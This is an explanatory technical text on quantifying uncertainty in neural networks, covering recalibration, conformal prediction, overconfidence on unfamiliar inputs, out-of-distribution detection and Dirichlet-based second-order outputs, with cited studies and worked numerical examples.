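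### Recalibrating predicted intervals

Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon (2018), in *Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression*, extended post-hoc calibration to regression. The developer measures the share of held-out outcomes that fell below each predicted percentile. If 90% fell below the predicted 96th percentile, that value becomes the corrected 90th percentile. Given enough data, this produces calibrated intervals for any regression model.

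The result is limited because it concerns only the average over all inputs. In an experiment on locating objects in images, *Evaluating and Calibrating Uncertainty Prediction in Regression Tasks* (2019) replaced the predicted uncertainties with random numbers unrelated to the actual errors, and Kuleshov and colleagues' method still calibrated them almost perfectly. The method can widen random intervals until 90% of them contain the outcome, but they remain too wide for some inputs and too narrow for others.

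### Sets and intervals with guaranteed coverage

Conformal prediction returns a set of classes or an interval instead of a corrected probability. The most common version, split conformal prediction, also uses held-out examples. The developer chooses a score that measures how badly a prediction fits an answer, such as the absolute error, and calculates it for each of m held-out examples. For a target coverage of 1 − α, the threshold is the score with rank

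⌈(1 − α)(m + 1)⌉

counting from the smallest, where the brackets mean rounding up. For a new input, the method returns every answer whose score is no higher than the threshold.

Suppose a network predicts how long operations will take, and its errors on nine held-out operations are 3, 5, 8, 10, 13, 16, 21, 27 and 40 minutes. An interval with 80% coverage uses the eighth smallest error, because 0.8 × (9 + 1) = 8. That error is 27 minutes, so if the network predicts 120 minutes for the next operation, the interval runs from 93 to 147 minutes.

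This works because the new operation's error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 10 among the ten errors, so it has an 80% chance of being among the eight smallest. The network doesn't have to be accurate, and the errors don't have to follow a bell curve. A poor network has the same coverage as a good one, but its intervals are wider.

The formal guarantee is P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α, where X is the new input, Y is its true answer and C(X) is the set or interval. It requires the held-out examples and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning that they are equally likely to have arrived in any order. Independent draws from the same population are exchangeable.

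The 80% probability is an average over possible held-out sets as well as new inputs, so the long-run coverage of a particular threshold can differ from it. The difference is typically about 12 percentage points with nine held-out examples and about 1.3 points with 1,000. A 95% interval needs at least 19 held-out examples. Nine are too few because the required rank would be 10.

For classification, a simple score is one minus the probability the network assigns to the true class. With a threshold of 0.85, the prediction set contains every class with a probability of at least 0.15. Probabilities of 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016 give a set with one class, while 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 give a set with two. A doctor who receives two possible diagnoses can see that the network's prediction is uncertain.

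### Intervals that vary with the input

In the operations example, every interval extends 27 minutes either side of the prediction, whether the patient is having a routine injection or major burn surgery. *Conformal Quantitative Predictive Monitoring of STL Requirements for Stochastic Processes* (2022) predicts whether a system with random behaviour will meet its formal requirements, and rejects ordinary conformal regression partly because of this fixed width.

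Conformalised quantile regression starts from intervals that already vary in width. For 90% coverage, a developer trains a network to predict the 0.05 and 0.95 quantiles. On held-out data, the score is the distance by which an outcome lies outside the predicted interval, or minus the distance to the nearer end if it lies inside. The developer finds the threshold q with the rank formula and returns

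[lower quantile − q, upper quantile + q]

Suppose the predicted intervals are 20 to 40 minutes for one operation and 60 to 180 for another. If q is 5, the correction widens them to 15 to 45 and 55 to 185. If the original intervals contained too many outcomes, q is negative and the correction narrows them.

*Conformalized Quantile Regression* (2019) introduced the method and proved that its coverage holds for any amount of data, provided the examples are exchangeable. According to *A Systematic Review of Conformal Inference Procedures for Treatment Effect Estimation* (2025), quantile regression can also approach the right coverage for each kind of input as the training data grow. With a finite amount of data, however, coverage is guaranteed only on average across inputs. The correction adds the same number of minutes to every interval, so it leaves in place any error the network makes about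 which operations vary most.

Crossed quantiles can cause problems here too. *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Efficiency in Conformalized Regression* (2025) proves that, for linear models, crossing becomes improbable with enough training data. But the frequent crossings in the share-price forecasts described earlier suggest that neural networks need a separate check.

### Why softmax scores can give misleading set sizes

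Conformal sets for classification should be small for easy inputs and larger for difficult ones. Akhavan Attar, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Softmax Is Not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)*, argue that scores based only on softmax probabilities often fail at this. In their example, a 56-layer ResNet had confidences of 1.0 and 0.998 on two CIFAR-100 images. A score based on softmax treats the two images almost alike, even though the network classified the first correctly and ranked the true class of the second 27th out of 100.

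Softmax discards the overall level of the logits. Akhavan Attar and colleagues recover it with the negative free energy, ln Σ exp(zₖ), which is 4.14 for logits of 4, 2 and 0 and 104.14 for logits of 104, 102 and 100. It was 32.49 and 14.08 for their two images, and on average it was also lower for the harder images in the test set.

One method multiplies each conformal score by a factor that increases with the negative free energy. The factor is large for familiar-looking inputs, so more wrong classes exceed the threshold and the prediction set shrinks. It is small for difficult inputs, so more classes stay in the set. The coverage guarantee still holds because the method scales the scores of held-out and new examples by the same rule.

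The team tested this on APS, a score that adds up the probabilities from the most probable class down to the true one, and on two related scores, RAPS and SAPS. The table shows the average number of classes per set at a target coverage of 95%. The network learned the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. Places365 contains photographs of scenes.

| Score | CIFAR-100: original | CIFAR-100: with energy | Places365: original | Places365: with energy |
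|---|---|---|---|---|
| APS | 6.91 | 6.49 | 14.91 | 93.40 |
| RAPS | 8.17 | 6.18 | 8.95 | 9.05 |
| SAPS | 7.47 | 5.94 | 8.82 | 9.53 |

The energy factor made the CIFAR-100 sets smaller, and all of them still had the intended coverage. The reduction was largest at high coverage. At 90% coverage, the CIFAR-100 sets hardly changed, and on ImageNet the APS sets grew slightly, from 1.60 to 1.66 classes.

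The scenes in Places365 are outside the network's 100 classes, so a large set is the better response. Only APS with the energy factor produced sets large enough to be a clear warning. With or without the factor, the RAPS sets for these scenes were about as large as the original sets for familiar images. The choice of score therefore mattered at least as much as the extra information from the logits.

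### When annotators disagree

All these corrections depend on held-out labels, and majority-vote labels hide disagreement among annotators. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* shows that fitting a temperature to such labels can make the probabilities worse.

Its simplest experiment uses artificial data in three clusters. In the middle cluster, 70% of annotators would choose one class and 30% another, but the majority label is always the first class, so a confidence near 1 looks correct during the fit. The best-fitting temperature was 0.62, which raised confidence. The ECE fell from 0.033 to 0.011 when measured against the majority labels, so a developer who had only those labels would have seen an improvement. But it rose from 0.063 to 0.096 when measured against labels drawn from the annotators' actual answers.

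The remedy is to fit the temperature to the annotators' individual answers. CIFAR-10H provides about 51 human labels for each of 10,000 small photographs. For a 50-layer ResNet, fitting to the majority labels gave a temperature of 2.03 and an ECE of 0.043 against human answers. Fitting to the full set of answers gave a temperature of 3.18 and an ECE of 0.015. One randomly chosen answer per image worked just as well as the full set, so a developer doesn't need many labels for each example, as long as they are individual answers rather than majority votes.

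More flexible corrections didn't help when the developer fitted them to majority labels. One with a full matrix had an ECE of 0.045, slightly worse than the single temperature. A rough adjustment that doesn't need individual answers reduced the ECE to 0.016. The developer takes the average probability that the network gives to classes other than the majority label, spreads that amount over all the classes in the labels, and then fits the temperature.

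The same problem affects conformal prediction. The paper cites work by Stutz and colleagues on skin conditions, where prediction sets based on majority labels fell up to 10 percentage points short of the intended coverage of expert opinion.

Whether annotators' answers are the right target depends on the task. For a blurred photograph or an ambiguous sentence, how people read it may be all there is to know. But a skin lesion either is or isn't malignant, and if a biopsy can determine which, the developer should calibrate against the biopsy results instead of the doctors' votes.

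### One correction for every input

Temperature scaling can't assign different confidences to two kinds of image that get the same logits, even if the network is always right about one kind and often wrong about the other. Isotonic regression has the same limit. If the network is underconfident about one kind of image and overconfident about another, raising the temperature makes the underconfidence worse.

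Several methods therefore calculate a separate temperature for each input. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* tested one that uses four features of the logits, such as the gap between the two largest. This method was no better than a single temperature in any of eight settings, although the developer's use of majority labels may have hidden some of its benefit.

Density-aware calibration (DAC) sets a separate temperature for each input, based on how far the input's features inside the network lie from those of known examples. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, found that DAC helped substantially on mammograms from a different scanner, had little effect on several other tasks, and made some results worse on tissue images with a different stain. A separate temperature for each input can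 help only if the features used to set it reliably predict the network's errors.

### When the data change

A temperature fitted on familiar data corrects the network's overconfidence on those data. Suppose it lowers average confidence from 90% to 80%, which matches the accuracy. If blurred photographs later reduce accuracy to 50% but confidence only to 70%, the network is overconfident again, and the temperature does not adjust to the change.

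In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) ran the first large comparison of uncertainty methods under such shifts. They distorted the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test images in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five levels of strength. With weak distortions, temperature scaling had a low ECE, about as low as the other methods'. Its ECE rose significantly as the distortions became stronger. Temperature scaling was still much better than no correction, but ensembles were better calibrated, and five networks were enough to get most of their advantage.

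Ovadia and colleagues tested temperature scaling on data about clicks on online advertisements. They simulated a changing market by replacing some of the category codes that describe each advertisement and its viewer with random ones. On the altered data, the network had a worse Brier score with temperature scaling than without it.

Artificial distortions may not represent the changes that occur in practice. Roschewitz and colleagues trained 420 image classifiers for eight tasks and tested them on realistic shifts, including wildlife cameras in new places and X-rays from other hospitals. They found that temperature scaling was more robust when they added a few unrelated pictures to the held-out data. For every task, including the medical ones, they used photographs of textures, equal to about 10% of the held-out set. This worked at least as well as a recent method designed for shifted data.

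A likely explanation is that no confident answer about a texture can be right, so the added pictures push the temperature up and lower confidence everywhere. That would also explain why calibration on familiar data often got worse. The developer has to decide in advance how much calibration on familiar data to give up to protect against a shift. Even a higher temperature can't stop many networks from being confident on inputs very far from their training data.

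Classifiers that Roschewitz and colleagues adapted from large pretrained networks such as CLIP were much better calibrated under shift than those they trained from scratch. After a further test, they attributed this to the pretraining rather than the networks' size. Correction after training still improved the adapted classifiers' calibration. Among uncorrected networks trained from scratch, those trained with both label smoothing and a reward for high entropy had the lowest ECE under shift on seven of the eight tasks. After correction, no training loss was consistently better than ordinary cross-entropy.

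Ensembles of three networks were better calibrated under shift than single networks, as in the 2019 study. Fitting a temperature to each network before averaging their probabilities worked best for ensembles. Adding the texture pictures often made ensembles worse, so advice for a single network doesn't necessarily apply to them.

Conformal prediction loses its guarantee when the data shift, because the new examples are no longer exchangeable with the held-out ones. If a hospital's move to a new building doubled all nine errors in the earlier example, only five would be 27 minutes or less, and the 80% interval would contain about 56% of the outcomes. The hospital would discover this only by recording how long operations in the new building took.

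## Why can a network be confident about inputs unlike its training data?

The usual training loss has no term that makes a classifier less confident about unfamiliar inputs. In many networks, confidence rises towards 1 as inputs move further from the training data. Yet the same networks are usually less confident about pictures of unfamiliar things than about pictures of familiar ones, often by enough to tell the two apart.

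### How confidence grows with distance

Many networks are built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Each unit is therefore either on or off for a given input to the network, and the on-off patterns divide the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions. Within each region, every logit is a fixed weighted sum of the input values plus a constant.

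Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, used this to prove that such networks become almost certain far from the data. Multiplying all the values of any input, such as a list of measurements, by a growing number *a* moves it along a ray, a straight line outwards from the origin. The regions are convex, so a ray that leaves one can't return to it. There are finitely many regions, so the ray must eventually enter one that it never leaves.

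From then on, each logit changes at a constant rate as a increases. If the rates differ, the gap between the fastest-growing logit and the others grows without limit. Suppose there are two classes and the gap is 0.5a − 1. Softmax gives the winning class a probability of 1 / (1 + exp(−gap)).

| Scale a | Gap | Confidence | Confidence at temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 4 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
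| 20 | 9 | 0.9999 | 0.989 |
| 38 | 18 | Above 0.9999999 | 0.9999 |

The network has learned nothing about inputs at a = 20. Its output there extends a trend from weights fitted to data much closer to the origin.

A temperature of 2 halves the gap, so confidence reaches 0.9999 at a = 38 instead of 20. A temperature of 10 delays this to a = 182. Any fixed temperature only delays the rise, because the gap keeps growing. Rejecting low-confidence predictions doesn't help at large a either, because confidence is high there.

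### When the theorem applies

The theorem covers networks with fully connected, convolutional and residual layers, and with average or max pooling, if their units are ReLUs or similar piecewise linear functions. It also requires that, within each region, no two classes have logits that depend on the input in the same way. Hein and colleagues find it hard to imagine a normally trained network that breaks this condition, unless its output is constant. Even when a network meets the condition, two logits can grow at the same rate along a few rays, so the theorem applies to "almost any" input rather than all of them.

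Radial basis function networks, an older design, instead become uncertain far from their training data. Each logit is a weighted sum over the training examples, and an example's contribution shrinks with its distance from the input in proportion to exp(−γ × distance²), where γ sets the rate. Far from every example, all the logits are close to zero, so each of K classes gets a probability of about 1/K. Hein and colleagues also calculated how far an input must be for the probabilities to be nearly equal. Suppose there are ten classes, γ is 1, and the weights that any two classes place on the examples differ by at most 100 in total. Every probability then lies between 0.09 and 0.11 once the nearest training example is more than 2.64 away. Hein and colleagues considered finding neural networks with a similar guarantee a very important open problem.

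The theorem also doesn't apply to networks that use layer normalisation, as most transformers do. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024) point out in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* that layer normalisation keeps the logits bounded. It rescales a layer's values separately for each input, so multiplying the input by 1,000 can't make the logits 1,000 times larger. Batch normalisation, however, keeps the logits bounded only for the training data. Even bounded logits can give high confidence, since a gap of 9 between the logits of two classes gives a confidence of 0.9999.

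Pixels have a maximum brightness, so an image can't be multiplied by ever larger factors, and the theorem doesn't apply to images directly. Hein and colleagues tested how much this matters by multiplying images of random noise until a network reached 99.9% confidence. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST digits, 8.1 for CIFAR-10 and 28.1 for SVHN. Most of the resulting images had pixel values above the maximum. When the team reduced these values to the maximum, the networks were still more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of the noise images.

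Values in tables of measurements often have no such bound. *Know Your Limits* (Ulmer and Cinà, 2020) proves that, under slightly stronger conditions than those of the original theorem, confidence still tends to 1 when only one feature grows. For example, if a hospital records one laboratory value in the wrong unit, that value may be 1,000 times too large while the patient's other values are normal.

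Ulmer and Cinà extended the analysis to ensembles and found that an ensemble's uncertainty scores settle at fixed levels as the input moves away from the training data. Suppose that, far from the data, four of five networks become certain of one class and the fifth becomes certain of another. Their average probabilities are then 0.8 and 0.2, and they stay there as the input moves further away. If all five become certain of the same class, the ensemble is certain too and shows no disagreement. An ensemble can therefore detect a distant input only if its members happen to extrapolate differently.

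The proof assumes that, in the final region, every logit depends on every feature. This can fail when the boundary between two classes runs parallel to the axis of the growing feature, because increasing that feature never moves the input away from the boundary. In one of the paper's two-dimensional examples, about 6.3% of the plotted points violated the assumption. An ensemble trained to have more varied members had smaller areas of constant uncertainty than an ordinary ensemble.

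### Training a network to doubt noise

To reduce this overconfidence, Hein and colleagues also trained the network on noise images and penalised any confidence in its predictions for them. They made half of the noise images by shuffling the pixels of training images and half from random values, then blurred them all and restored the contrast. Each training batch contained equal numbers of real and noise images.

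The simpler version, CEDA, trains on the noise images unchanged. The stronger version, ACET, searches for a small change to each noise image that makes the network as confident as possible, then trains on the changed image. The search can alter each pixel value by up to 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1.

To test the results, they used confidence to detect unfamiliar images. Hendrycks and Gimpel had introduced this baseline, known as maximum softmax probability, which treats an input as unfamiliar if its confidence is below a threshold. The AUROC measures how well this works without requiring a choice of threshold. Suppose three familiar images have confidences of 0.99, 0.90 and 0.60, and two unfamiliar ones have 0.95 and 0.50. The familiar image has the higher confidence in four of the six possible pairs of a familiar and an unfamiliar image, so the AUROC is 67%. A value below 50% means that the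 unfamiliar images usually have the higher confidence.

The table gives the average confidence and then the AUROC for networks trained on CIFAR-10. Their average confidence on the CIFAR-10 test images was about 0.95 with all three methods.

| Unfamiliar images | Ordinary training | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.800; 85.0% | 0.327; 97.8% | 0.263; 98.1% |
| Photographs (CIFAR-100) | 0.764; 85.6% | 0.761; 85.0% | 0.764; 85.2% |
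| Noise | 0.825; 82.7% | 0.100; 100% | 0.100; 100% |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 1.000; 3.5% | 0.985; 3.2% | 0.112; 99.9% |

CEDA removed the network's confidence in ordinary noise but left the network almost certain about noise that a search had altered slightly. ACET largely removed this confidence too. Neither method raised the error rate on CIFAR-10, which was 8.9% for ordinary training and CEDA and 8.4% for ACET.

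Both methods made house numbers much easier to detect but had no useful effect on CIFAR-100, whose photographs look more like those in CIFAR-10. Results were similar for a network trained on handwritten digits. With ACET, its average confidence fell from 0.65 to 0.24 on pictures of clothing, but only from 0.82 to 0.75 on handwritten letters. Low confidence on noise is therefore weak evidence that a network will have low confidence on objects that share the shapes and textures of its training classes.

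Training with ACET also does not remove the behaviour that the theorem describes. It raised the median factor needed for 99.9% confidence from 8.1 to 45.3 on CIFAR-10, but left it at 9.9 on CIFAR-100. After the team capped the pixel values at the permitted maximum, the SVHN network trained with ACET was still more than 95% confident about half of the images.

### An extra class that wins in the end

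Another approach is to add a class for "none of these" and train it on unrelated images. If the new class has an ordinary logit, the theorem still applies, and one of the original classes may grow faster. Rashid and colleagues avoid this with a method called PreLoad, which computes the extra logit from the squares of the network's internal features:

extra logit = Σᵢ wᵢ × (feature i)² + b

All the weights wᵢ are positive. Far out along a ray, the features of a ReLU network grow in proportion to the scale a. The original logits also grow at most in proportion to a, but the extra logit grows with a².

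Suppose the two original classes have logits of 0.5a − 1 and 0, and the extra class has a logit of 0.01a² − 5. At a = 20, the three logits are 9, 0 and −1, so the network is still almost certain of the first class. The extra class's logit becomes the largest at about a = 57, and at a = 70 it is 44 to the first class's 34, which gives the extra class nearly all the probability. The proof guarantees that this eventually happens for almost every input to a ReLU network, but not how large a must be. For inputs closer to the data, PreLoad relies on training with 300,000 random images.

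Rashid and colleagues set each detector's threshold so that it accepted 95% of familiar images, then measured the share of unfamiliar inputs it accepted. In the table, lower values are better. The distant inputs are random noise multiplied by 10,000. The last two columns are averages over six collections, four of images and two of noise. Outlier exposure trains the network to give equal probabilities to all classes on the random images.

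| Method | CIFAR-10 network: distant inputs | CIFAR-10 network: six collections | CIFAR-100 network: six collections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 100% | 51.1% | 77.2% |
| Outlier exposure | 100% | 11.7% | 60.2% |
| Ordinary extra class | 20% | 5.7% | 27.5% |
| PreLoad | 0% | 6.0% | 25.9% |

The 20% for the ordinary extra class is an average over five runs. Its large error bar is consistent with accepting every distant input in one run and none in the other four. PreLoad accepted none of the distant inputs in any of the tests. A detector based on the density of the features also accepted none, but with the CIFAR-10 network it accepted 38.0% of the unfamiliar inputs in the six collections.

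PreLoad and the ordinary extra class did about equally well on the six collections, so most of the improvement on these more realistic inputs must come from the extra class and its training images. The squared features fix the problem of distant inputs. The two problems are separate, since outlier exposure greatly improved detection on the six collections but detected none of the distant inputs.

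### Why low confidence still reveals many unfamiliar images

Pearce and colleagues noted that a network's confidence detects unfamiliar images with an AUROC between 75% and 99%, depending on the data sets and the network. If training left confidence on such images completely arbitrary, the AUROC should be about 50%. Methods designed to capture uncertainty typically add only 1 to 5 percentage points. Pearce and colleagues looked in the network's last layer for the reason confidence works this well.

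That layer receives a list of features, which we can picture as an arrow, and has a weight vector for each class. A class's logit is the length of the feature arrow, times the length of the class's weight vector, times the cosine of the angle between them. High confidence therefore requires a long feature arrow that points clearly towards one class.

Suppose a network has three class vectors of length 1, spaced 120 degrees apart. A feature vector of length 6 pointing along the first class vector gives logits of 6, −3 and −3 and a confidence of 0.9998. If its length falls to 2, confidence drops to 0.91. If its length stays at 6 but it points halfway between two class vectors, confidence is 0.50.

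Evenly spaced class directions help because they leave a lot of room for unfamiliar inputs to receive low confidence. If the confidence threshold accepts 95% of familiar images, an unfamiliar image is rejected if it lands closer to a boundary between classes than 95% of the training data do. When the training classes form tight clusters far from the boundaries, images that land in most of the space between the clusters are rejected. Pearce and colleagues proved, for an idealised network, that evenly spaced directions give the lowest cross-entropy when training also penalises large weights. They found approximately this arrangement in real networks, although the directions for related classes, such as breeds of dog, were somewhat closer together.

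Researchers tested whether the arrangement of the class directions matters by fixing them before training a small network on three of the MNIST digits. Every arrangement gave an accuracy of about 99.5%. But the AUROC for telling digits from pictures of clothing was high only when the directions were evenly spaced or the network learned them itself. Accuracy on the digits therefore couldn't be used to identify the arrangements that were bad at detecting unfamiliar images.

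Even with well-spaced classes, a network would be confident about an unfamiliar input if that input produced a long feature vector pointing toward one class. Pearce and colleagues argue that deep networks tend to prevent this because training adjusts their layers to respond to patterns that distinguish the training classes and to discard other information. An unfamiliar image contains fewer of these patterns, so its feature vector is usually shorter. It also tends to combine them in unusual ways, so the vector points between the classes.

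To check this, they trained a network on digits reduced to 9 × 9 black-and-white pixels, then gave it more than 100 million random patterns. The patterns with the highest confidence in each class were noisy but had visible traces of the corresponding digit, which suggests that confidence was related to similarity to the training data. This effect was stronger in deeper networks.

This also explains why popular illustrations of overconfidence can mislead. They usually plot inputs with two features, where a network has little to filter out and the obvious way to create an outlier is to scale up the feature values of an ordinary example. Pearce and colleagues argue that such outliers poorly represent unfamiliar images, and question whether a digit with brighter pixels should count as unfamiliar.

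### What causes the failures

A softmax detector can still miss unfamiliar images. Their features may lie beyond the training clusters, where confidence is even higher than for familiar images. The theorem describes this kind of extrapolation, but for the raw input rather than the features. The features may also coincide with those of familiar images, and then no score calculated from the last layer can tell the images apart.

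Pearce and colleagues estimated the effects of extrapolation and overlapping features with 18-layer ResNets. They trained networks on each of five data sets and used the other four as unfamiliar images. They compared softmax entropy with a density score, which measures how closely the training data surround an input's features. Extrapolation doesn't undermine a density score, so they attributed the score's advantage over entropy to extrapolation. They attributed the density score's shortfall from 100% to overlapping features.

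| Training data | AUROC: entropy | AUROC: density | Points lost to extrapolation | Points lost to overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 96.3% | 99.5% | 3.2 | 0.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 88.7% | 98.5% | 9.7 | 1.5 |
| SVHN | 90.9% | 93.2% | 2.3 | 6.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.7% | 89.3% | 3.6 | 10.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.6% | 82.5% | 2.0 | 17.5 |
| Average | 88.4% | 92.6% | 4.2 | 7.4 |

The original table lists 0.7 for overlap on CIFAR-10, but this appears to be a misprint for 10.7, which is the difference between the AUROC of 89.3% and 100% and the only value that fits the average of 7.4. The caption also describes a third problem, confidences so close to 1 that the computer rounds them to the same number, as the main cause of failure, although its measured effect was zero.

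On average, overlap was a larger problem than extrapolation. This was true of the three data sets with coloured photographs, but extrapolation was the larger problem for the two simplest data sets. Both estimates are rough. The extrapolation figure includes the effect of ambiguous training images, which a softmax detector treats as unfamiliar because they rightly have low confidence. The overlap figure includes any weakness of the density score, so the true share may be smaller.

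In a second test, large-scale pretraining almost eliminated the failures. Pearce and colleagues took a network pretrained on ImageNet and adapted it separately to satellite images, cancer images, pets, flowers and beans. Entropy then had an average AUROC of 99.5%. This may be because the network had learned features for many kinds of object and so confused fewer of them. But the test was also easy because these collections look very different from one another.

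### Worst cases and averages

The theorem is compatible with good benchmark scores. It proves that inputs on which the network is extremely confident exist in almost every direction, whereas an AUROC measures how well a detector ranks typical images from a particular collection. For example, Hein and colleagues' ordinary CIFAR-10 network had an AUROC of 85.0% on house numbers but only 3.5% on noise altered to raise its confidence.

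Whether the worst case or the average matters more depends on where the inputs come from. The worst case matters more if an attacker can search for it, or if a faulty sensor or a wrong unit can produce a value far outside the training range. The average is more relevant for an ordinary camera pointed at new objects. Pearce and colleagues warn that their tests used unrelated data sets, and that softmax confidence may work less well on other kinds of unfamiliar data.

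### Unfamiliar classes that look familiar

Newer benchmarks test this by separating "near" images, which resemble the training classes, from "far" ones. *BootOOD* (2025) notes that near images are widely considered the hardest case, and that many of their categories differ from the training classes only in fine detail. For networks trained on ImageNet, the usual near collections are SSB-hard and NINCO. Far collections include iNaturalist (pictures of plants and animals) and Textures.

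The table gives the AUROC of softmax confidence. The ImageNet results come from *Don't Replace, Complement* (2026) and the CIFAR-100 results from *RankOOD* (2025). Swin-T and ViT are transformers.

| Network | Training data | Near images | Far images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 76.0% | 85.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 73.5% | 86.0% |
| Swin-T | ImageNet | 76.8% | 86.3% |
| Network in *RankOOD* | CIFAR-100 | 80.3% | 77.8% |

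All three ImageNet networks were 9 to 13 points worse on near images than on far ones. Filtering plausibly explains this, since a dog breed missing from the training data still has fur, ears and a muzzle, which the network has learned to respond strongly to. Unbounded logits can't be the main cause, because the gap was larger for ViT and Swin-T, which use layer normalisation, than for ResNet-50.

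The CIFAR-100 network did slightly worse on far images than on near ones, so visual distance doesn't always make detection easier. Its AUROC was 78.5% for CIFAR-10 photographs but 76.1% for MNIST digits, which look nothing like its training data. Far collections also vary widely in difficulty. In *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026), softmax confidence had an AUROC of 94.0% on iNaturalist but 85.0% on Textures, which is barely above the 84.4% on NINCO, a near collection. For ImageNet, *DAVIS* (2026) adds a third near collection and two more far ones, so its averages aren't directly comparable with those in the table.

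Results can be even more uneven for specialized networks. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) studies networks each trained on a single kind of image. In one set of tests, softmax confidence had an AUROC of 98.4% for a network trained on colon images, 79.4% for food and 56.3% for rocks, which is close to guessing.

Other scores calculated from the logits don't reliably solve the problem. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) compares many detectors on the near ImageNet collections. Softmax confidence had an AUROC of 73.5%, or 73.2% with temperature scaling. The largest raw logit scored 68.3%, and the free energy, which uses the overall level of the logits, scored 62.4%. A score based on distances between features reached 80.1%. But in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, the free energy did slightly better than softmax confidence, averaging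 88.0% against 86.1% over five near and far collections.

A detector with an AUROC in the seventies can be of little practical use. With the ViT in *Don't Replace, Complement*, a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted 82% of the near unfamiliar ones. Suppose 100 of 10,000 images show classes the network never learned. The detector would flag about 18 of them, along with 495 familiar images, so only about one warning in 28 would be correct.

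## Can one network tell noise in the data from its own ignorance?

Suppose a network predicts from X-rays whether a bone needs a cast, and it gives each scan in a large group a probability of 0.5. Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*, describe two situations that would produce this output. In the first, every scan is ambiguous, with an even chance that the bone needs a cast. In the second, half the scans clearly show a bone that needs a cast and half clearly show one that doesn't, but the network can't tell them apart.

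All the uncertainty in the coin world is data uncertainty, which no network can remove, whereas in the hidden-groups world it is all model uncertainty, because a network that could tell the groups apart would make no errors. A developer needs to know which world applies, because improving the network is worthwhile only in the second.

A softmax network trained on one label per scan outputs 0.5 in both worlds, because half the group's labels are 1 either way. Hardly any scan occurs twice, so one can't tell from the training data whether a second label for the same scan would match the first. Checking calibration doesn't help, because 0.5 is perfectly calibrated in both worlds.

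### Comparing several networks

Mukhoti and colleagues demonstrated the problem with five softmax networks with one-dimensional inputs. The classes overlapped between −4.5 and −3.5 and between 3.5 and 4.5, and inputs between −2 and 2 were out-of-distribution. All five networks had high entropy where the classes overlapped, but between −2 and 2 the entropy was high for some networks and low for others.

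An ensemble can use this disagreement. It splits the entropy of the average prediction into two parts, much as the law of total variance does for quantities:

entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of the predictions + mutual information

The networks' average entropy estimates data uncertainty, and the mutual information estimates model uncertainty. The mutual information is zero when all the networks agree. If one network gives a class a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.1, the average is 0.5, with an entropy of 0.69. Each network's own entropy is 0.33, which leaves 0.37 for the mutual information. If both networks output 0.5, the entropy of the average is again 0.69, but the mutual information is zero. In the demonstration, the mutual information was high only between −2 and 2.

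Networks that share a weakness can also agree with one another, as Abbas and colleagues found in regression. In the hidden-groups world, five networks that all fail to distinguish the groups will all output 0.5, so the mutual information will be zero, as in the coin world. Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024) observed this in *Experts Don't Cheat*, on an artificial problem where the true probability varied both slowly and rapidly. Even with plenty of data, an ensemble got the true probabilities wrong in one region and showed little uncertainty there.

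### Distributions over probabilities

A single network can instead output a second-order distribution, which describes how plausible each possible set of class probabilities is. The usual choice is the Dirichlet distribution, which has one positive parameter per class. The mean probability of a class is its parameter divided by the sum of all the parameters. A larger sum concentrates the distribution more tightly around its mean.

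With two classes, parameters of (1, 1) and (100, 100) both give a mean of 0.5. But the standard deviation is 0.29 under (1, 1), where every probability from 0 to 1 is equally plausible, and only 0.035 under (100, 100).

The parameters work like counts of past observations. One more label of class 1 changes (1, 1) to (2, 1) and raises the mean from 0.5 to 0.67. The same label changes (100, 100) to (101, 100) and raises the mean from 0.5 to only 0.502.

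Many of these networks obtain the parameters by exponentiating the logits. Logits of 4, 2 and 0 give parameters of 54.6, 7.39 and 1, and the mean probabilities of the resulting distribution are exactly the softmax probabilities. Adding 1 to every logit leaves these means unchanged but multiplies every parameter by about 2.7. Softmax discards the overall level of the logits, but here it is treated as a measure of how much the network has learned. The accuracy of that measure depends on how training sets the level.

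### Training a second-order output

Malinin and Gales introduced prior networks in 2018, training them on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs. *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (Shen, Ryu and colleagues, 2024) describes the training targets. For a familiar input from the first of three classes, the target is a concentrated distribution such as (101, 1, 1). For an unfamiliar input, it is the flat distribution (1, 1, 1). The loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the target and the network's output. The original version needed an extra cross-entropy term to classify accurately, but a later version reversed the direction of the divergence and did better without one. Malinin and Gales call the spread of the output "distributional uncertainty". The developer chooses which inputs receive the flat target, so the method gives no assurance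 about inputs unlike those examples.

Evidential classification, which Sensoy and colleagues also proposed in 2018, needs no unfamiliar inputs. The loss for each example is

expected squared error + λ × divergence from (1, …, 1)

The squared error compares the label with a probability vector drawn from the network's Dirichlet distribution, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is meant to keep the parameters near 1 unless the data justify larger values. Sensoy and colleagues measure model uncertainty as the number of classes divided by the sum of the parameters. With two classes, this uncertainty is 1 for parameters (1, 1) and 0.01 for (100, 100).

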